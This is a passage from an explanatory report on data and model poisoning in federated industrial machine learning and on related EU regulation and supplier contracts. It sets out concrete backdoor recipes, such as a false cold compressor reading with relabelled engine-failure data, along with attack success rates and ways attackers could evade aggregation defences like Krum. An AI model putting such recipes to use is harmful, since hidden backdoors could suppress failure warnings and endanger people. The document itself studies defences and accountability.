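The researchers also tested the trimmed mean, which removes the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With four operators, this is the same as the median.

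An error of 84 cycles makes the model useless, since its estimates only go up to 125. If the four operators' honest updates were identical, multiplying one of them by −10 would make the average (3 − 10) / 4 = −1.75 times the honest update, so the model would unlearn faster than it normally learns. Multiplying by −2 instead would make the average +0.25 times the honest update, which should only slow the training down. The error still rose to 73.60 in that case, presumably because operators whose engines wear differently send quite different updates.

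The median protected the model fairly well against one attacker but failed against two, because it needs an honest majority. Krum's error was 23.81 under each of three attacks because it selected the same honest operators' updates whatever the attacker sent. That figure is an average of five runs, four with errors near 19 and one with an error of about 41. Mitra and colleagues attribute the high error to Krum selecting an honest operator whose model fitted poorly.

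Krum's success against two attackers depended on their false updates being far apart. With four operators and f = 1, Krum's total for each update includes only the distance to the nearest other update. The two attackers calculated their updates separately, and multiplying both by −10 also made them ten times as far apart. If the attackers had sent identical updates, which the study didn't test, the distance between them would have been zero and Krum would have selected the false update in every round.

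Krum's mathematical guarantee requires at least 2f + 3 operators, where f is the number of attackers it is set to tolerate. That means five operators for one attacker, so the guarantee doesn't cover any of the results with four. When the researchers repeated the tests with six operators, two attackers still pushed the trimmed mean's error to 84.02, compared with 37.27 for the median and 20.56 for Krum. With six operators and f = 1, two identical extreme updates would no longer defeat Krum, because each update's total includes the distances to its three nearest neighbours, and at least two of a malicious update's neighbours would be honest.

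### A false temperature that hides a failing engine

To plant the backdoor, a dishonest operator alters 30% of its 30-cycle windows, or roughly 7.5% of all the training data. In each one, it sets the compressor's outlet temperature at the last cycle to 3.5 standard deviations below average and changes the labels to "not about to fail" and 125 cycles left. It then trains normally on this data and sends an update of ordinary size. The backdoor barely changes the model's error in predicting remaining life.

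The attack success rates in the table show how often the model gave no warning of an imminent failure when the false temperature was present.

| Test | Average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 94.9% | 49.8% | 6.4% |
| Six operators | 45.8% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Four operators, more varied flight conditions | 99.9% | 92.6% | 16.1% |

The warnings also looked normal on clean data. With plain averaging and four operators, their F1 score was 0.891 without the trigger and 0.093 with it. The attack's low success rates under Krum suggest that an unusually cold reading rarely suppresses the warning unless the model has learned to respond that way. Adding honest operators also weakened the attack, since one attacker among six has less influence than one among four.

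Mitra and colleagues chose the size of the temperature drop because it worked in their simulation, and they say they have not validated it on readings from real engines. If readings followed a normal distribution, one this low would occur about once in 4,300 cycles, so a simple range check could flag it. They did not test how well smaller drops work.

To hide a failing engine at another airline, the attacker would need to alter that engine's readings as well as plant the backdoor. A broken sensor that read far too low might have the same effect by accident.

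The researchers recommend testing the joint model on deliberately altered readings in every round. This seems feasible if the trigger is a single reading, because 17 sensors, 30 cycles and ten possible values per reading give 5,100 triggers to try, and the model is small, with about 30,000 weights. If the trigger combined two readings, there would be about 13 million to try. The server would also need some trustworthy recordings of failing engines, which the operators may not want to share.

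Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a similar danger in electricity grids. They simulated a distribution grid and trained a model to recognise voltage faults. A second model learned to make small changes to the grid's readings so that the fault model would classify them as normal operation. The altered training examples came from normal operation, so their labels were correct.

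Jean and Kuniyilh report that the attack succeeds with 10% of the training data poisoned, but they support this with graphs of F1 scores and give no attack success rate. The attack grew stronger as the poisoned share increased. The backdoored model's accuracy on clean data was 84%, compared with 87% for a model without the backdoor. The attacker needs some access to the training process, and the tests included no defences. The result makes backdoors in sensor data more plausible outside aviation, but it is weaker evidence than the engine study and doesn't involve federated learning.

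### What protection costs honest operators

Krum makes the joint model less accurate even without an attack. The model's error was then 18.65 cycles, about 12% higher than with plain averaging, because Krum discards three of the four updates in every round. So the model can learn about fan wear only in rounds when Krum selects an operator whose engines have it.

When the four operators trained separately, their average error was 17.92 cycles. Mitra and colleagues write that a joint method has no value if it does worse than this, but they don't apply that standard to Krum, which does slightly worse. The difference is within the variation between runs, so it doesn't show that Krum is harmful. Still, an operator worried about sabotage might do just as well by training alone.

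Plain averaging does better than the paper suggests. The researchers say it recovers almost none of the benefit of pooling the data, but they base this on a single run with an error of 17.95. Their five-run average is 16.59, about a third of the way from the error with separate training to the 13.77 of one model trained on all the data.

Krum can add more error than it prevents. With more varied flight conditions, swapped labels raised the error to 28.13 under plain averaging and to 31.54 under Krum. With six operators, the median seems the better compromise against a single attacker. It reduced the backdoor's success rate to 11.6%, and its error without an attack was 16.36, slightly lower than with plain averaging.

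The study doesn't report how often each rule excluded an honest operator, or whether honest operators with fan wear were excluded more often than the others. They may have been, because in the tests with one attacker among four operators, the attacker was one of the two with fan wear, which left the other with no honest partner whose engines were similar. Phan and colleagues note that many defences perform poorly when participants' data differ, as they typically do in industry.

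One way to accommodate unusual fleets is to let each operator keep its own final layers and share only the feature extractor. This reduced the error to 15.02 cycles, although the researchers tested each operator's model only on its own kind of engine, which is easier. It protected poorly against the backdoor because the poison was in the shared layers. The backdoor's success rate against honest operators averaged 63.3% and ranged from 14.1% to 100%. The lowest figure came from a run in which the researchers kept the model from round 11, before the backdoor had fully developed.

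Applying Krum to the shared layers reduced the success rate to 2.8% but raised the error under attack from 15.79 to 17.63 cycles. This was the safest combination in the study, though operators lost much of the accuracy they had gained from personal final layers.

### Attackers who resemble honest participants

The server can test each participant's model instead of comparing updates. Valadi, Englund and colleagues (2022) tried this at AI Sweden and Dakota State University in *Detection and Prevention Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*. After each round, their server measures every model's accuracy on the same test pictures and flags any model whose accuracy is too far below the average.

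Ten participants, two of them dishonest, each received an equal share of a set of everyday photographs and trained for 16 rounds. When the dishonest participants gave random labels to about a third of their photographs, the server flagged them in 16 of 32 cases and wrongly flagged honest participants in 3 of 128. It flagged "lazy" participants, who return the server's weights without training on their own data, in only 6 of 32 cases, all in the first three rounds.

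Excluding the lazy participants didn't help. The final model was 1.14 percentage points less accurate than normal, compared with 1.01 points when they stayed. Valadi and colleagues think this was because the model lost the excluded participants' training data. In a group of four airlines, wrongly excluding one would remove a quarter of the engines, and perhaps all the examples of some kind of failure.

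The method would probably miss the engine backdoor, which leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged. It might also flag honest operators, since a model trained only on compressor wear could do badly on engines with worn fans. Valadi and colleagues exclude a participant after three flags in ten rounds, so an honest operator can have an occasional bad round, but one with an unusual fleet could fall below the average every time and be excluded. They name differences in participants' data as a likely weakness but didn't test for it.

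Attackers can also make their updates look more like honest ones. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) attacked federated models that classify steel defects, faults on power lines and surface textures. Eight of the 20 participants were dishonest and trained on generated pictures that resembled one class but were labelled as another. On the power-line pictures, the distance between the average dishonest model and the average honest one, by a simplified measure, was less than a fifth of that in three older attacks.

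The finished models classified 83.97% of test pictures from the chosen class as the attacker's class. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as the improvement over older attacks, but the improvement in its results is 15.57 to 30.8 percentage points.) With Krum and two newer defences, the attack's average success rate was still 67.17%, while the older attacks averaged 16% to 30%.

These results don't contradict Krum's success in the engine study, where one operator in four was dishonest and didn't try to evade the defence. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapts to Krum could defeat it, and cite an attack on a few selected layers that got past a version of Krum with up to 97% success. But Liu and colleagues needed control of 40% of the participants, and average accuracy fell by almost nine percentage points. A group of factories that tested the joint model on trusted pictures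 would probably notice such a loss, especially if it checked each class separately.

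## What laws, official guidance and contracts require

A company that builds a model from other people's data and weights mostly decides how carefully to check them, but the European Union's AI Act sets a minimum for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, Article 15(5) requires these systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the protection must cover data poisoning (manipulated training data) and model poisoning (manipulated pretrained components).

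The article lets companies choose their measures, as long as these suit the risks and circumstances. It doesn't require hashes or label audits, or set a maximum attack success rate. It applies directly to few industrial models, and nobody has to comply before December 2027.

### When an industrial model counts as high-risk

Under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, a model in a physical product is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an independent assessment under one of the EU laws listed in the Act. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. The definition excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, automation or performance optimisation, but includes systems whose failure would endanger health and safety.

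The camera in the example is not a safety component if the brackets it inspects hold up office bookshelves, because a missed scratch would only cost money. A missed crack in a bracket that holds brake lines could kill someone, but the Omnibus doesn't make clear whether that danger comes from the camera's failure or only from the bracket. The camera's maker also may not know where the brackets end up.

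The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates don't depend on when the standards appear.

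A maker that sold at least one unit of a product type before the relevant date can keep selling that type without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. If retraining doesn't count, a maker could keep retraining an old product on unchecked data for years.

### Machinery, tractors and aircraft

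A station with a powered arm that pushes rejected brackets off the belt is probably machinery, though a camera on a stand is not. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to most such products, and Article 15 is not one of them. Eurogip, a French workplace safety organisation, explains that a machine maker will therefore not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the Act.

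The European Commission must add requirements to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), that reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Their wording will determine how much protection against poisoning a machine maker has to provide.

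The Machinery Regulation's own rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023); the Omnibus did not change that date. Section 1.1.9 of the Regulation's Annex III requires makers to identify the software and data on which a machine's safety depends, and to protect them adequately against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software, whether legitimate or not.

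Suppose the arm stops whenever the camera detects a hand. If an intruder swaps the model file on the machine, section 1.1.9 clearly applies. But if someone mislabelled training pictures of hands a year earlier, the machine runs exactly the file its maker installed, so there is no intervention to record. It is unclear whether the protected "data" include training pictures that never leave the maker's office.

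The maker is still responsible for the result. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that would lead to a hazardous situation. It also requires that errors in the control logic not lead to one. A robot arm that fails to stop for a person's hand because of an error in its model would seem to breach these rules, however the error got there. The section also forbids hazardous changes to settings or rules by the machine or its operators, including during a learning phase. That wording fits a machine that learns on the factory floor better than one whose maker retrains the model elsewhere and sends out an update.

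Control systems must also be able to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy, data on safety decisions must be kept for one year. An investigator could use the version log to find out when a faulty model reached the machine, but not which pictures the maker had trained it on. The Regulation allows these records to be used only to prove conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

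The Machinery Regulation does not cover tractors and cars that come under their own approval laws, but it does cover machinery mounted on them. The AI Act amended those approval laws instead of regulating such vehicles directly. Similarly, when the Commission writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account. An airline's model for planning engine maintenance would fall under those aviation rules only if it counted as a safety component.

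### Third-party components under the Cyber Resilience Act

For an inspection camera with no safety role, the most relevant law may be the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), which sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements". It applies from 11 December 2027, according to Wikipedia's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

The Act will require manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and to exercise due diligence when they build in other companies' components, according to DataGuidance's summary. The compliance website Sorena describes these as separate duties and says the maker of the finished product is responsible for the whole product. Under Article 13(5), that maker must verify that outside components don't undermine the product's compliance. According to Sorena's page on due diligence, the components don't need CE marking,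 the sign that a product meets EU requirements, and how thoroughly a component must be tested depends on its role and risk.

A downloaded feature extractor looks like a third-party component in this sense. But due diligence requires only a reasonable effort. An OEM that verified the publisher, compared the hash and searched for known vulnerabilities might have met its obligation even if it missed a learned backdoor.

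Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves makers a second assessment. However, an assessor used to ordinary software may thoroughly check passwords and the servers that deliver updates but give little thought to training data. A recital in the Omnibus limits this rule to requirements that the maker's declaration of conformity covers, so an assessor should check whether the declaration covers poisoning.

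### Official guidance and industry advice

Governments have also published non-binding advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and published a new edition in 2025. *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, by the law firm Foley, cites the January 2024 edition, which recognises that attackers may target training data, model parameters or code while a model is learning. A company that buys data or weights can use such a taxonomy to decide which attacks to ask its suppliers about.

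In May 2025, US agencies and their partners published guidance on AI data security. In December 2025, they published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run plants and machines. In 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its G7 partners issued guidance on AI bills of materials. Ignoring these documents doesn't in itself break the law, but a customer can make them binding by writing them into a contract.

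OWASP, a community project rather than a government body, gives the most detailed advice for buyers. Its *Development-time threats* recommends protecting training data, test data and weights as assets, and suggests asking model vendors for detailed security assessments and for signatures that cover every file the model needs. It also recommends keeping external data and data collected in operation in separate storage areas, and watching for suspicious changes, such as edits made outside office hours.

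OWASP warns that ISO 27001, a widely used standard for information security, doesn't explicitly cover the environment in which a company develops its models. A labelling contractor could hold a valid certificate without listing its labels among the assets to protect. When choosing a supplier, the OEM should ask to see its list of protected assets.

### An AI bill of materials for the bracket camera

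An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI product. The OEM's entry for one version of the bracket camera's model might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Bracket inspection 3.2, released 4 March |
| Starting weights | Feature extractor from a model hub, with publisher, version and hash |
| Publisher's account of its training data | "Photographs from the public web" |
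| Public data | 8,000 pictures, copied on 12 January, with one hash per picture |
| Contractor's data | 28,000 pictures, with batch numbers and a log of who set each label |
| Field data | 4,000 pictures from forty factories, with station numbers |
| Software | Training library and labelling tool, with versions |
| Change since 3.1 | Field data added |
| Test | 98% correct on 2,000 trusted pictures |

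If the maintainers of the public dataset announce that someone poisoned it in February, the OEM can see from the entry that its copy is older. If the poisoning was in December, the OEM can find every model version that used the dataset and tell the affected factories. Without the entry, an engineer would have to reconstruct this from old scripts and emails, which may not have been kept.

The entry doesn't show whether the starting weights contain a backdoor or whether the contractor's labels are correct. The hash confirms only that the OEM has the file it approved. The publisher describes its training data in five words, but the data may include a billion pictures, and someone could have altered any of them. The OEM also can't list what a supplier has concealed or doesn't know.

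Lists from different suppliers may also be hard to compare. Foley notes that software bills of materials have mature formats, such as SPDX and CycloneDX, while standards for AI are still developing. One supplier may list every dataset by version while another writes "proprietary images".

### What a supplier contract can add

The law firm Foley describes an inspection tool that begins to miss defects after its vendor updates the model. The cause could be ordinary drift, corrupted training data, a compromised model file or an undisclosed outside service, and the manufacturer can't find out which if the contract never required the vendor to keep records. Foley recommends contract clauses to prepare for such a dispute, but it sells help with these contracts and gives no evidence that the clauses have prevented an attack.

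Foley recommends that the vendor document the model's origin, training and fine-tuning history, data sources, tests and known limitations. The vendor should also state that these records are materially accurate and complete. If the vendor wants to keep some details secret, the contract can require an independent security review or have a third party hold the details and release them under agreed conditions.

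The vendor should update the records when it retrains the model, changes an important dataset or replaces a component, and notify the customer of material changes before they affect production. The contract needs to define "material". If an OEM retrained every week and sent a notice each time, each factory would receive 52 notices a year, and staff would soon stop reading them. A new labelling contractor or new starting weights would warrant a notice more than another batch of routine pictures.

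Foley also recommends a right to audit the vendor if inaccurate documentation contributes to a failure. An audit after a failure may come too late to catch poisoned labels, so it would be safer to agree in advance that the OEM can relabel a random sample before it trains on the data. The vendor should pass the same duties on to its own suppliers, including labelling firms and cloud providers, so that it can obtain the information it has promised.

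The AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 25(4) requires a system's provider and the suppliers of its models, tools, services and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. But the article exempts anyone who publishes components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission also does not have to carry Article 25 over to machinery, so a machine maker will have to negotiate for this information.

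If a company buys an AI system intended for a harmless use and turns it into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified in advance that the system should not be changed into a high-risk one.

### Who is responsible when the data or weights are bad

Suppose the OEM downloads a backdoored feature extractor, and cameras that use it later pass defective brackets in several factories. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the OEM is responsible for the finished product, including its outside components. The publisher of the extractor may be an anonymous account in another country that has no contract with the OEM. If the extractor has an open-source licence, the publisher would not have to sign a contract even if the camera were high-risk.

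The OEM can therefore meet this duty only in part, because no available test can rule out a backdoor. According to Legal 500, providers of general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. That may help a company that fine-tunes a language model, but a network that only turns photographs into features would not normally count as a general-purpose model. Even a complete summary would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted or overlooked.

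If a labelling contractor's employee enters false labels, the OEM is still responsible to its customers and has to recover its losses from the contractor. For a high-risk system, Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act would probably require a written agreement between the two companies, since labelling is a service, and Article 10 would require the training data to meet quality criteria. Neither rule applies to an ordinary inspection camera, and the OEM's rights against the contractor then depend mainly on their contract.

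Article 15(5) is also hard to apply to this case because it refers to unauthorised third parties, and the OEM authorised the contractor to set the labels. A court might decide that this authorisation doesn't cover deliberately false labels. If the contract sets a maximum error rate for each kind of defect, the OEM doesn't have to rely on that argument or prove intent. Even then, the OEM may recover little of what a recall costs if the contractor has only twenty employees.

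The gap is widest when a customer falsifies machine data. Suppose a forklift's owner turns back its hour meter, and the maker trains a maintenance model on the false hours. Forklifts are machinery, so the maker must protect the data on which safety depends, but hour-meter readings may not qualify. These rules concern the machine's design and don't require the owner to send truthful data.

The maker can write such a duty into its terms of sale, along with a right to exclude the machine's data and inspect its meter. Foley's clauses don't cover this because they protect a buyer from its vendor, and here the maker is the vendor and needs protection from the buyer. Another customer whose forklift breaks down because of the false data has no contract with the dishonest owner. That customer can complain only to the maker, which may be unable to identify the source if it collected the data anonymously.

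### Should provenance records be mandatory?

Foley writes that without provenance records, "causation becomes conjecture". A single buyer often can't get these records through a contract, because the information was lost several steps earlier. The OEM may have bought a model from a company that fine-tuned someone else's network, whose publisher had combined datasets from other groups. If the publisher kept no record of those datasets, no later company can recreate one. A general legal duty would apply to all of these companies, including those too large to negotiate with a small camera maker.

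The main objection is the burden of compliance. The European Union itself gave a heavier burden than expected as a reason for the Omnibus, and most European companies are small or medium-sized. Volunteers who publish free model weights might stop if they had to document every training image, which would leave OEMs more dependent on a few large suppliers.

The declarations may also fail to reveal poisoning. An attacker can submit a false one, and an honest publisher can correctly name a dataset without knowing that someone has poisoned it. Foley concedes that a vendor's own statements may not be reliable enough for major litigation or a forensic investigation.

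Both objections are weaker for facts that an auditor can check. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of all 40,000 bracket pictures would fill about 1.3 megabytes. An auditor can recompute them from the stored files, and can compare version numbers and delivery dates with the supplier's invoices. An auditor has no similar way to check a statement that workers labelled the pictures carefully.

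A law that required only hashes, versions, dates and suppliers would therefore cost much less than one that required a full history of every dataset. It would help companies trace and remove poisoned material after someone had found it, but would do little against an undiscovered backdoor.
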